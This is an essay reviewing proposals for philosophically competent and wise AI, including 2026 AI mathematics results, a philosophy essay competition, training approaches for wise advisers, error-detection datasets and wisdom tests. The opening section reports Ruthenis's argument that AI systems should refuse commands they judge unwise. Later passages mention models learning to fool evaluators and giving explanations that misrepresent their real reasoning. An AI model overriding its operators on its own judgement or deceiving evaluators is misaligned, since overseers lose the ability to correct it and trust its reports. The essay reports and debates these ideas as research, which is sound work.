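Ruthenis didn't think a philosophically competent AI would automatically correct the people giving it orders. Suppose its excited operators tell it to solve world hunger, picturing helicopters dropping crates of food. The AI could do what they mean in several ways. It could send the helicopters, or use aeroplanes because they are more efficient. It could warn that a sudden worldwide operation might alarm governments and let the operators reconsider. It could also judge that they are too confused to make such a decision and insist on teaching them first.

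A system built to follow the surface meaning of commands would become very good at understanding and carrying them out, but would have no reason to ask whether a wiser person would have given them. Ruthenis's stranger example involves blackmail by a distant party the system can't communicate with, a hostile counterpart to acausal trade. Left alone, the system might rightly ignore the threat. If it first explained the situation to its operators, they might wrongly order it to give in.

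Ruthenis therefore wanted AI systems to emphasise philosophical competence as much as possible and to refuse commands they judged unwise. People would then lose some of their ability to correct a system with bad judgement. They would keep more of it if the system instead warned its operators and gave them a chance to stop, but the operators could still go ahead with an unwise command. Ruthenis also noted that developers need some philosophical competence to see why their system should require it of them, a catch-22 for which the essay offers no solution.

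### What AI discovered in 2026

In 2024, Ruthenis wrote that language models had learned a huge number of abstractions from people but could not derive new ones, so they would not be good at any type of philosophical reasoning. Ruthenis thought they might still write graduate-level essays or complete formulaic engineering projects.

They have since done much more. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts with 337 results on open problems, as Weinberg (2026) reported in *Those OpenAI Math Results* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. The average result took about three hours of computing.

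In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Since the 1990s, researchers had had a method that ran in linear time, meaning that its running time grew in proportion to the size of the network, but it used random choices. They had wanted one without random choices for decades. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

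The algorithm is a new solution to an old problem. Everyone already agreed on what a network, a cost and linear time were, and on what would count as success, so in Ruthenis's terms, H was given. Ruthenis also suggested that several people often make well-defined discoveries at about the same time, while few could have made the conceptual ones. By that test, proving VP ≠ VNP was a well-defined discovery, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns which formulas are hard to compute using only addition and multiplication.

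The October release also included a harder case for Ruthenis, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof the night it came out. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted her as writing that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers had been using. Nobody had given the system that concept. To count as a new ontology, the concept would have to pass the test that phlogiston failed, by being useful beyond this proof.

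So the claim that language models can't derive new abstractions no longer holds, since they can invent a concept when a precise problem needs one. These results are weaker evidence that they can do what Ruthenis cared about most, noticing that the concepts in a confusing subject are wrong and finding better ones before anyone has stated the problem properly. Ruthenis's division between finding an ontology and routinely applying one also leaves out an important kind of work, the enormous search among familiar concepts that proving an old conjecture can take.

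The results partly support Ruthenis on the need for definitions. Nobody had to define mathematical insight before AI could produce it, but mathematicians had a reliable test of success. For some of the October proofs, that test included a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Philosophers have no comparable test for most of their questions.

### Testing AI on philosophy itself

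In 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compared his role to that of a heavy-handed PhD supervisor. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. This shows that a model can do much of the work of a publishable paper, but Goldstein contributed the part most relevant to Ruthenis's claim, the thesis.

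The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell set up a more direct test. Their *AI Philosophy Competition* asked for original essays on any philosophical topic, written primarily by AI. Entrants could submit up to three, each with a report on how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The essay prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

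Entrants could give their AI systems some guidance and choose which essays to submit, so the results will show more about what people can get from these systems than about what the systems would do alone. Every entry also needed a human "custodian" with a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but could not find a custodian. Clips objected that the contest would only show "what an AI does when a human vouches". Weinberg wasn't sure that the email was genuine.

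Another test will follow in 2027, when the Marc Sanders Foundation offers a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind. Entrants may use AI, but they must remove anything that would reveal whether they did (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

Hiding this from judges may be important, because philosophers' standards seem to shift. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reported on a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophers and had them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the participants increasingly recognised AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered philosophical. They may have been learning what philosophy really requires, or they may have been changing their standards to avoid accepting the evidence. The same question applies to anyone who defends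 Ruthenis's 2024 claim by setting a stricter standard for what counts as a new ontology.

### Three essays on machine philosophers

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel, two of the runners-up, proposed that language models lack a more specific ability, which they called cross-context deduction. It means drawing conclusions from premises found in different places. For example, one document might contain a philosopher's view that all lying is wrong, and another an argument that bluffing at poker is lying. A model with this ability could conclude that the philosopher should condemn bluffing, even if that conclusion had not appeared in any document. Popper and von Stengel thought this was the hardest type of deduction for language models and especially useful in philosophy, and they suggested ways to test and train it.

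Manley thought Ruthenis had confused two meanings of "deduction": reasoning from the general to the particular, and reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is deductive only in the second sense. He also saw nothing especially deductive about philosophy, because a philosopher can usually choose between disputable premises that guarantee a conclusion and safer premises that merely support it.

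"Context" had two meanings as well. For people, it meant roughly a field or source of information, while for a language model it meant the text a user supplies. A user can put ethics and physics into the same prompt, so connecting fields well doesn't necessarily require the ability Popper and von Stengel wanted to train.

Nguyen thought they had still identified a distinct enough ability, but this was the proposal she worried would boost dangerous capabilities. It would also do little for philosophy as Ruthenis defined it, since deduction works with concepts the reasoner already has.

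Ruthenis treated moral judgement, which Jacob Sparks also wrote about, as another case of finding abstractions. In this account, people start with feelings about particular acts and work out what those feelings respond to. If stealing still feels wrong when you imagine that you would certainly get away with it, fear of punishment isn't the whole reason. People can then combine such findings into broader values. But someone must decide which feelings, such as violent impulses, to leave out, and Ruthenis admitted that this decision involves an "ought".

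That decision is close to the ability Sparks considered distinctive of moral reasoning, which is to step back from one's own motives, and from any particular description of one's actions, and ask whether to act on them. Sparks argued that current AI systems may make morally correct decisions without this ability. Moral judgements also seem to work as both beliefs and desires, which fits badly with the usual division between the two.

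Sparks saw promise in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but thought researchers would have to rethink what they mean by action, reward, value and uncertainty. Nguyen liked the account of morality but strongly disagreed with this part. She doubted the connection between uncertainty and moral reflection and wasn't convinced that reinforcement learning was more promising than training on examples. Sparks later changed how he presented the argument.

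Jimmy Alfonso Licon asked why philosophers should want to automate philosophy. Many say they want to discover deep truths, such as those about right and wrong or free will. People have always handed tasks to those better equipped for them, so, he argued, philosophers who care about the truth have a reason to help build artificial philosophers that will eventually outdo them. Saad wanted more academic philosophers to engage with this idea. The argument has less force for those who value working things out for themselves, since a machine can't do that for them.

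Some philosophers have since taken up similar projects. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) predicted that AI systems would drive a significant part of philosophical research and make the discipline much more dependent on capital. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) described Pensatura, a working prototype that he and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It records arguments, their premises and the objections to them so that later inquiries can build on this record. It also uses Lean to check the arguments it can formalize.

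Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most philosophical disputes are about whether the premises are true. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games proof "so horribly written" that she needed AI help to read it, but its Lean certificate still gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem. A certificate for an equally unreadable argument about free will would not show that its premises are true. Manley expected people to want to inspect an artificial philosopher's whole chain of reasoning before trusting its conclusions. Philosophers who take Licon's advice would therefore still have to assess the premises.

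## Practical proposals: training wise advisers and building tools

In the closing comments that AI Impacts published, Manley distinguished between two goals that entrants had pursued. Some wanted AI to improve human thinking, while others wanted AI systems that are wise themselves or that reach philosophical conclusions on people's behalf. The goals are separate because an AI system could help philosophers assess premises without being any good at philosophy itself.

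The entries made Manley more optimistic that people could build wise AI, but also hesitant about whether they should, partly because of Delaney's argument about reasoning that nobody can check. He thought people most needed AI's help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He guessed that tools for human reasoning would help more with this than wise machines would, though he thought systems that reason carefully and legibly about human values might be an exception. Building such systems largely serves the goal of improving human reasoning too, since people who can follow a system's reasoning can also learn from it.

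### Four ways to train a wise adviser

Chris Leong wanted the AI itself to be wise. His essay *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compared four ways to achieve this, and he described his ratings of them as essentially "hot-takes".

His favourite was imitation learning, which means training a model on examples of chosen people's behaviour so that it behaves like them. A developer would take a model trained on internet text and train it further on better and better material, such as published philosophy and serious discussions, ending with everything available from people the developer considers wise. The developer would then make a separate version for each of these people, and users could consult several versions and have them debate.

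The main advantage is that developers can check the results. A model rewarded for sounding wise may learn to fool its evaluators. If it is instead trained to predict what a particular person would say, developers can ask that person whether it is right. For a dead thinker, they can leave some of the writings out of the training data and test how well the model predicts them. Each adviser's views would also be coherent. Leong's example was that Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of the two could be foolish.

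The approach depends heavily on whom the developers can recruit. The wisest people may refuse, or may not have left enough data for an accurate imitation. Only living participants can answer new questions when the model is unsure of their views. Someone also has to decide who is wise, which is subjective. Leong replied that training a model on people's ratings of wisdom involves subjective choices too, and that imitation learning at least makes them obvious.

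Leong's "direct approach" is to show a model examples of wise advice and then reward it for answers that people rate as wise. This is easy to do because developers already train models this way, and optimisation is powerful. But people disagree about what wisdom is, and they may need to see how advice works out in many situations over a long time before they can rate it. Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Or they may rate an ambiguous answer as wise because its sensible meaning seems obvious to them, while someone else reads it in a different, equally reasonable way and does something very unwise.

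Under the principled approach, researchers would first work out what wisdom is and then build a system that follows the principles they found. A system built on a complete theory would give the most coherent advice. Leong doubted that anyone would get close to completing such a theory, even in fifty years, because each new framework would reveal large blind spots in the one before. He thought researchers might still find enough principles to build a system that could improve its own wisdom.

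The much less ambitious scattergun approach would have a model pick from a fixed collection of wise sayings and anecdotes, using past users' ratings to decide which ones suit the situation. This is easy to build, and a model that can't write its own text has less room to manipulate anyone. But the user gets unconnected sayings and very little help applying them.

Leong's original submission was mainly an argument for imitation learning. Nguyen wasn't convinced by the argument and found the overview of alternatives more valuable. Leong had written the entry in bullet points, and Nguyen suspected that they hid gaps in the argument. Saad had nominated the entry for a top prize because it weighed rival approaches and the obstacles to each exceptionally well. After this feedback, Leong split the entry in two and put less emphasis on imitation.

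By 2025, Leong had moved further in that direction. He had led a project on wise AI advisers at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety, and no longer wanted to commit to one approach. He still considered imitation learning especially promising, but thought it needed much more investigation before he could justify calling it the right path. He had also come to think that people should work on theory and implementation at the same time, because those who work only on theory can miss practical problems that would make a project fail. Funding had been easier to find than he expected. He had also become more willing to defend bullet points.

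### Copying answers or learning to choose

A model could reproduce a wise person's answers without learning how that person reached them. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and nine other psychologists and computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, raised this problem for AI training in general. They defined wisdom as a set of abilities for solving problems that analysis can't settle, for instance because values conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes.

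Rules of thumb are part of wisdom in this sense, but they often conflict. "Look before you leap" is good advice in some situations, and "he who hesitates is lost" in others. So people also need metacognition, the monitoring and control of their own thinking. They use it to work out what information they are missing, which rule to follow and whether the result makes sense. In one of the article's examples, a world-class cardiologist realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history, and consults him. Leong's scattergun approach would supply both proverbs and leave the metacognition to the user.

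Developers usually reward a model for its output, whatever process produced it. Johnson and colleagues suggested training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as intellectual humility, and then to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. Developers might also need to change how models are built, for example by making a model stop and reconsider, or seek outside verification, whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

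This is closest to a modest version of Leong's principled approach, with a few principles that psychologists have already studied in people. Imitation learning could also include some of it, because Leong wanted living participants to write out reasoning they would normally skip. Both plans have trouble when stated reasoning differs from actual reasoning. Johnson and colleagues cited evidence that models' explanations often misrepresent how they reached their answers. A model could therefore earn its reward by naming the right strategy while reaching the answer some other way.

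### The wisdom explosion

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong asked whether people should aim for a wisdom explosion, in which wiser AI helps produce still wiser AI, instead of an intelligence explosion. The process could extend beyond a single AI system, and Leong preferred a version in which people and their AI advisers, perhaps across several cooperating organisations, make each other wiser.

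He began with the case against pursuing an intelligence explosion. Powerful AI tends to spread, because researchers want to publish, open-source developers share their work and spies steal secrets. Defenders have to stop every attack, because one success is enough. As more groups catch up, the leaders race to stay ahead. This favours reckless groups over those that take time to work out what would be wise, and governments can't adapt quickly enough.

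Leong expected wisdom to favour more responsible people. Reckless groups would be less interested in it and find it harder to start the process because they had little wisdom to put in. If they did get hold of a wise system, they might ignore it or realise how foolish they had been. Responsible groups could use their own systems to persuade the others without manipulating them.

The process could sustain itself because wiser people are better at recognising good advice and noticing which assumptions to question, which makes it easier for them to become wiser still. Leong also thought the process might not require the most powerful models, since the wisest people aren't always the cleverest, in which case it could begin before an intelligence explosion. He admitted that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made this less likely, because it suggested that computation at the time of answering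 would matter more.

The argument is weakest on feedback. AI developers can improve a model's mathematics or coding by giving it problems with known answers. Leong acknowledged that this is harder with wisdom and concluded that developers would have to be more careful. But in the other essay he wrote that people can typically confirm wisdom only by observing many situations over long periods. The process will be slow if each round of improvement has to wait for that confirmation. Having the advisers judge one another's advice can be faster, but any blind spot they share will survive every round and may get worse.

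Reckless groups may also have a use for wisdom. A company racing to build powerful AI would presumably pay well for an adviser that could spot large errors in its strategy, which is all that the competition's definition of wisdom requires. Leong's argument works only if wisdom also includes some concern for others. Johnson and colleagues offered a little evidence for this link, citing research in which people with wise metacognition were more cooperative and more oriented towards the common good. They only speculated that this would hold for AI, and listed the malicious use of wise AI as an open question.

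### Recchia's datasets

In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia picked out some skills that help people avoid large errors and proposed collecting examples of each, without trying to define wisdom. Developers could train models on the examples or include them in prompts.

The most basic skill is finding false statements. A harder one is noticing when an argument misleads without saying anything false, perhaps by leaving out inconvenient facts. The entry's summary also mentions task decomposition, or splitting a big job into parts. Recchia wanted models to recognise cumulative errors too, where each step looks reasonable but small mistakes add up to a wrong or absurd conclusion.

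People can sometimes tell that they have made such a mistake without knowing where. Suppose someone solves 3x + 4 = 19 and gets x = 6. Putting 6 back into the equation gives 22, so there must be a mistake in the working. Recchia suggested finding similar checks for arguments in many fields. Researchers could take arguments known to be sound, ask a model to add subtle errors that lead to a false conclusion, and keep the errors that the model itself fails to detect. They could then train it on examples of successful checks, including checks of arguments that contain no errors.

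Recchia's example of a plan with harmful side effects is a detailed business plan that includes buying a certain quantity of a rare mineral. That quantity is close to the entire global supply, and some cancer treatments depend on the mineral, but the step sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't realise this. A model would have to notice the problem without anyone asking about cancer.

Recchia mainly had scalable oversight in mind, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a person or a weaker model. In another, a model critiques someone else's answer. Both work only if the models point out real flaws. If a model is good at finding flaws in mathematics but bad at it in economics or philosophy, people need to know before they rely on its criticism in those subjects. Recchia therefore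 mainly asked whether training on examples from several fields would improve error detection in others.

These skills could also make a badly motivated system more dangerous. Recchia argued that if simple training can bring out a skill, the model largely has it already, so much of the risk already exists. He was unsure about this, and would worry if training on cumulative errors made a model much better at planning in general.

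Nguyen thought the proposal was promising but that its success would depend on exactly what went into the datasets. In Nguyen's view, the original version gave so little guidance on this that anyone building them would almost have to start from scratch. Recchia added more ideas about the content before publication. Nguyen also noted that the proposal didn't examine whether extra data improves wisdom. Saad preferred this kind of sensible, fairly obvious proposal to further attempts at theoretical insight, and noted that philosophers could start building such datasets straight away.

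Recchia was already working on such datasets, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presented five, with about 2,400 items that experts had judged reliable. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict logical rules. Most items contain a question and a long solution. Experts marked whether the solution was sound and, in most of the datasets, what was wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could tell good solutions from bad ones and identify the error.

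On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best score was 69%. The hardest test used arguments that correctly judged whether a computer program worked but gave bad reasons, so checking the answer could not reveal the flaw. The best model found the flaw in only 40% of these arguments, and human experts in 26%. The experts disagreed with one another, however, so some items may have been ambiguous.

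The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may well do better. Recchia and colleagues also did not train any models on the data, so the main question of the 2024 essay remains unanswered. None of the datasets contains anything like the mineral plan. They cover the parts of the proposal where experts can most easily agree on what counts as an error.

### Tools for human thinking

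Richard Yetter Chappell and Maximilian Noichl wanted to use AI to organise philosophy. Yetter Chappell proposed a map that would place every paper in the PhilPapers database according to what it contributes and which papers it cites. It would show the main disagreements and unanswered objections. Philosophers could then earn recognition for filling a real gap, not just for getting a paper past referees. Noichl built a pilot version, using automated tools to map some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. He accepted that there were good reasons to doubt, as Ruthenis did, that language models would soon produce interesting philosophy on their own, but thought they were clearly good enough to help map it. Saad saw the pilot as a proof of concept for Yetter Chappell's idea. Nguyen liked both, but didn't think that improving academic philosophy was the most relevant way to make advanced AI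 go well.

Paal Fredrik S. Kvarberg's tool would help people keep track of how their beliefs support one another. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link beliefs and record how the probability of each depends on the others. Suppose officials think a flood barrier has an 80% chance of holding if an engineering report is sound and a 40% chance if it isn't. If they are 70% confident in the report, the barrier has a 68% chance of holding (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). If they then find a serious mistake in it and their confidence drops to 20%, the chance falls to 48%. AI would help to build the network and connect evidence to it, so that people without training could see what supports a conclusion. Kvarberg had already built and experimented with prototypes. Nguyen appreciated this but doubted that the tool would have a big impact. Its results depend heavily on the numbers people enter, and a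 neat diagram could make poor guesses look more reliable than they are.

Jordan Arel proposed a research organisation that would study existential risk using AI workflows, in which language models carry out a set series of steps. As the workflows improved, they would take over more of the research, including research on how to make AI wiser. This resembles the mixture of people and machines in Leong's wisdom explosion. Arel thought the system would be unusually easy to inspect, because everything outside the underlying model would happen in ordinary language. Nguyen found the plan reasonable but fairly vague.

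Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley wanted institutions that advise governments, such as the research organisation RAND, to start building AI advisers. At first, these would mostly summarise and clarify what human experts think. Later they might guide the experts' discussion and reframe its questions, and eventually they might largely replace the expert discussion behind a government decision. Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for better decisions, but didn't think the proposal was concrete enough to make adopting them much easier.

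Manley gave this proposal as an example of AI that can help people without being wise. That seems right for the early stages. But Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley also wanted the system to answer the questions officials should have asked, which requires judgement about what matters. By the last stage, officials would rely almost entirely on the system's wisdom and would need some way to test it.

### Testing for wisdom

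Johnson and colleagues suggested starting with tests that psychologists already use on people. A participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between things that are hard to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Raters score the reflection against set criteria. For AI, researchers would need new scenarios, because models may have seen the published ones in training. Some scenarios should involve choices an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Raters would have to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. Even with such tests, Johnson and colleagues thought nothing could substitute for real-world experience, and they wanted society to introduce such systems slowly.

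Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposed a test in which the situation keeps changing. For example, an AI system advising on whether to release research data should reconsider its advice if an audit finds a new privacy risk, but not if someone merely asks again more insistently. The test scores both abilities and counts the lower score, so a system can't do well just by never changing its advice. In one invented example, a system that always refuses to release the data gets full marks for steadiness but responds adequately to only one of three important changes. It scores one third, whereas averaging the two scores would have given it two thirds.

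In an exploratory study with an earlier set of criteria, Piran gave five medical scenarios, including chest pain and stroke, to DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Claude and two versions of ChatGPT. Each scenario had six stages, which introduced new evidence, irrelevant details or manipulative pressure. The registered evaluators, seven physicians and two AI researchers, rated the responses from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. In the 71 completed records, the lowest ratings tended to be for long-term consequences, which is close to what the competition's organisers worried about. Piran warned that the records can't be used to rank the chatbots or to establish that the new test works.

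The full study would also examine whether wisdom scores help predict which systems decide well, beyond what measures of general ability already predict. If they don't, it would be harder to argue that wisdom, at least as this test measures it, can lag behind other abilities. Piran provisionally planned to use 256 scenarios and two set-ups from each of twelve model families, which would require up to 1.24 million ratings from people.
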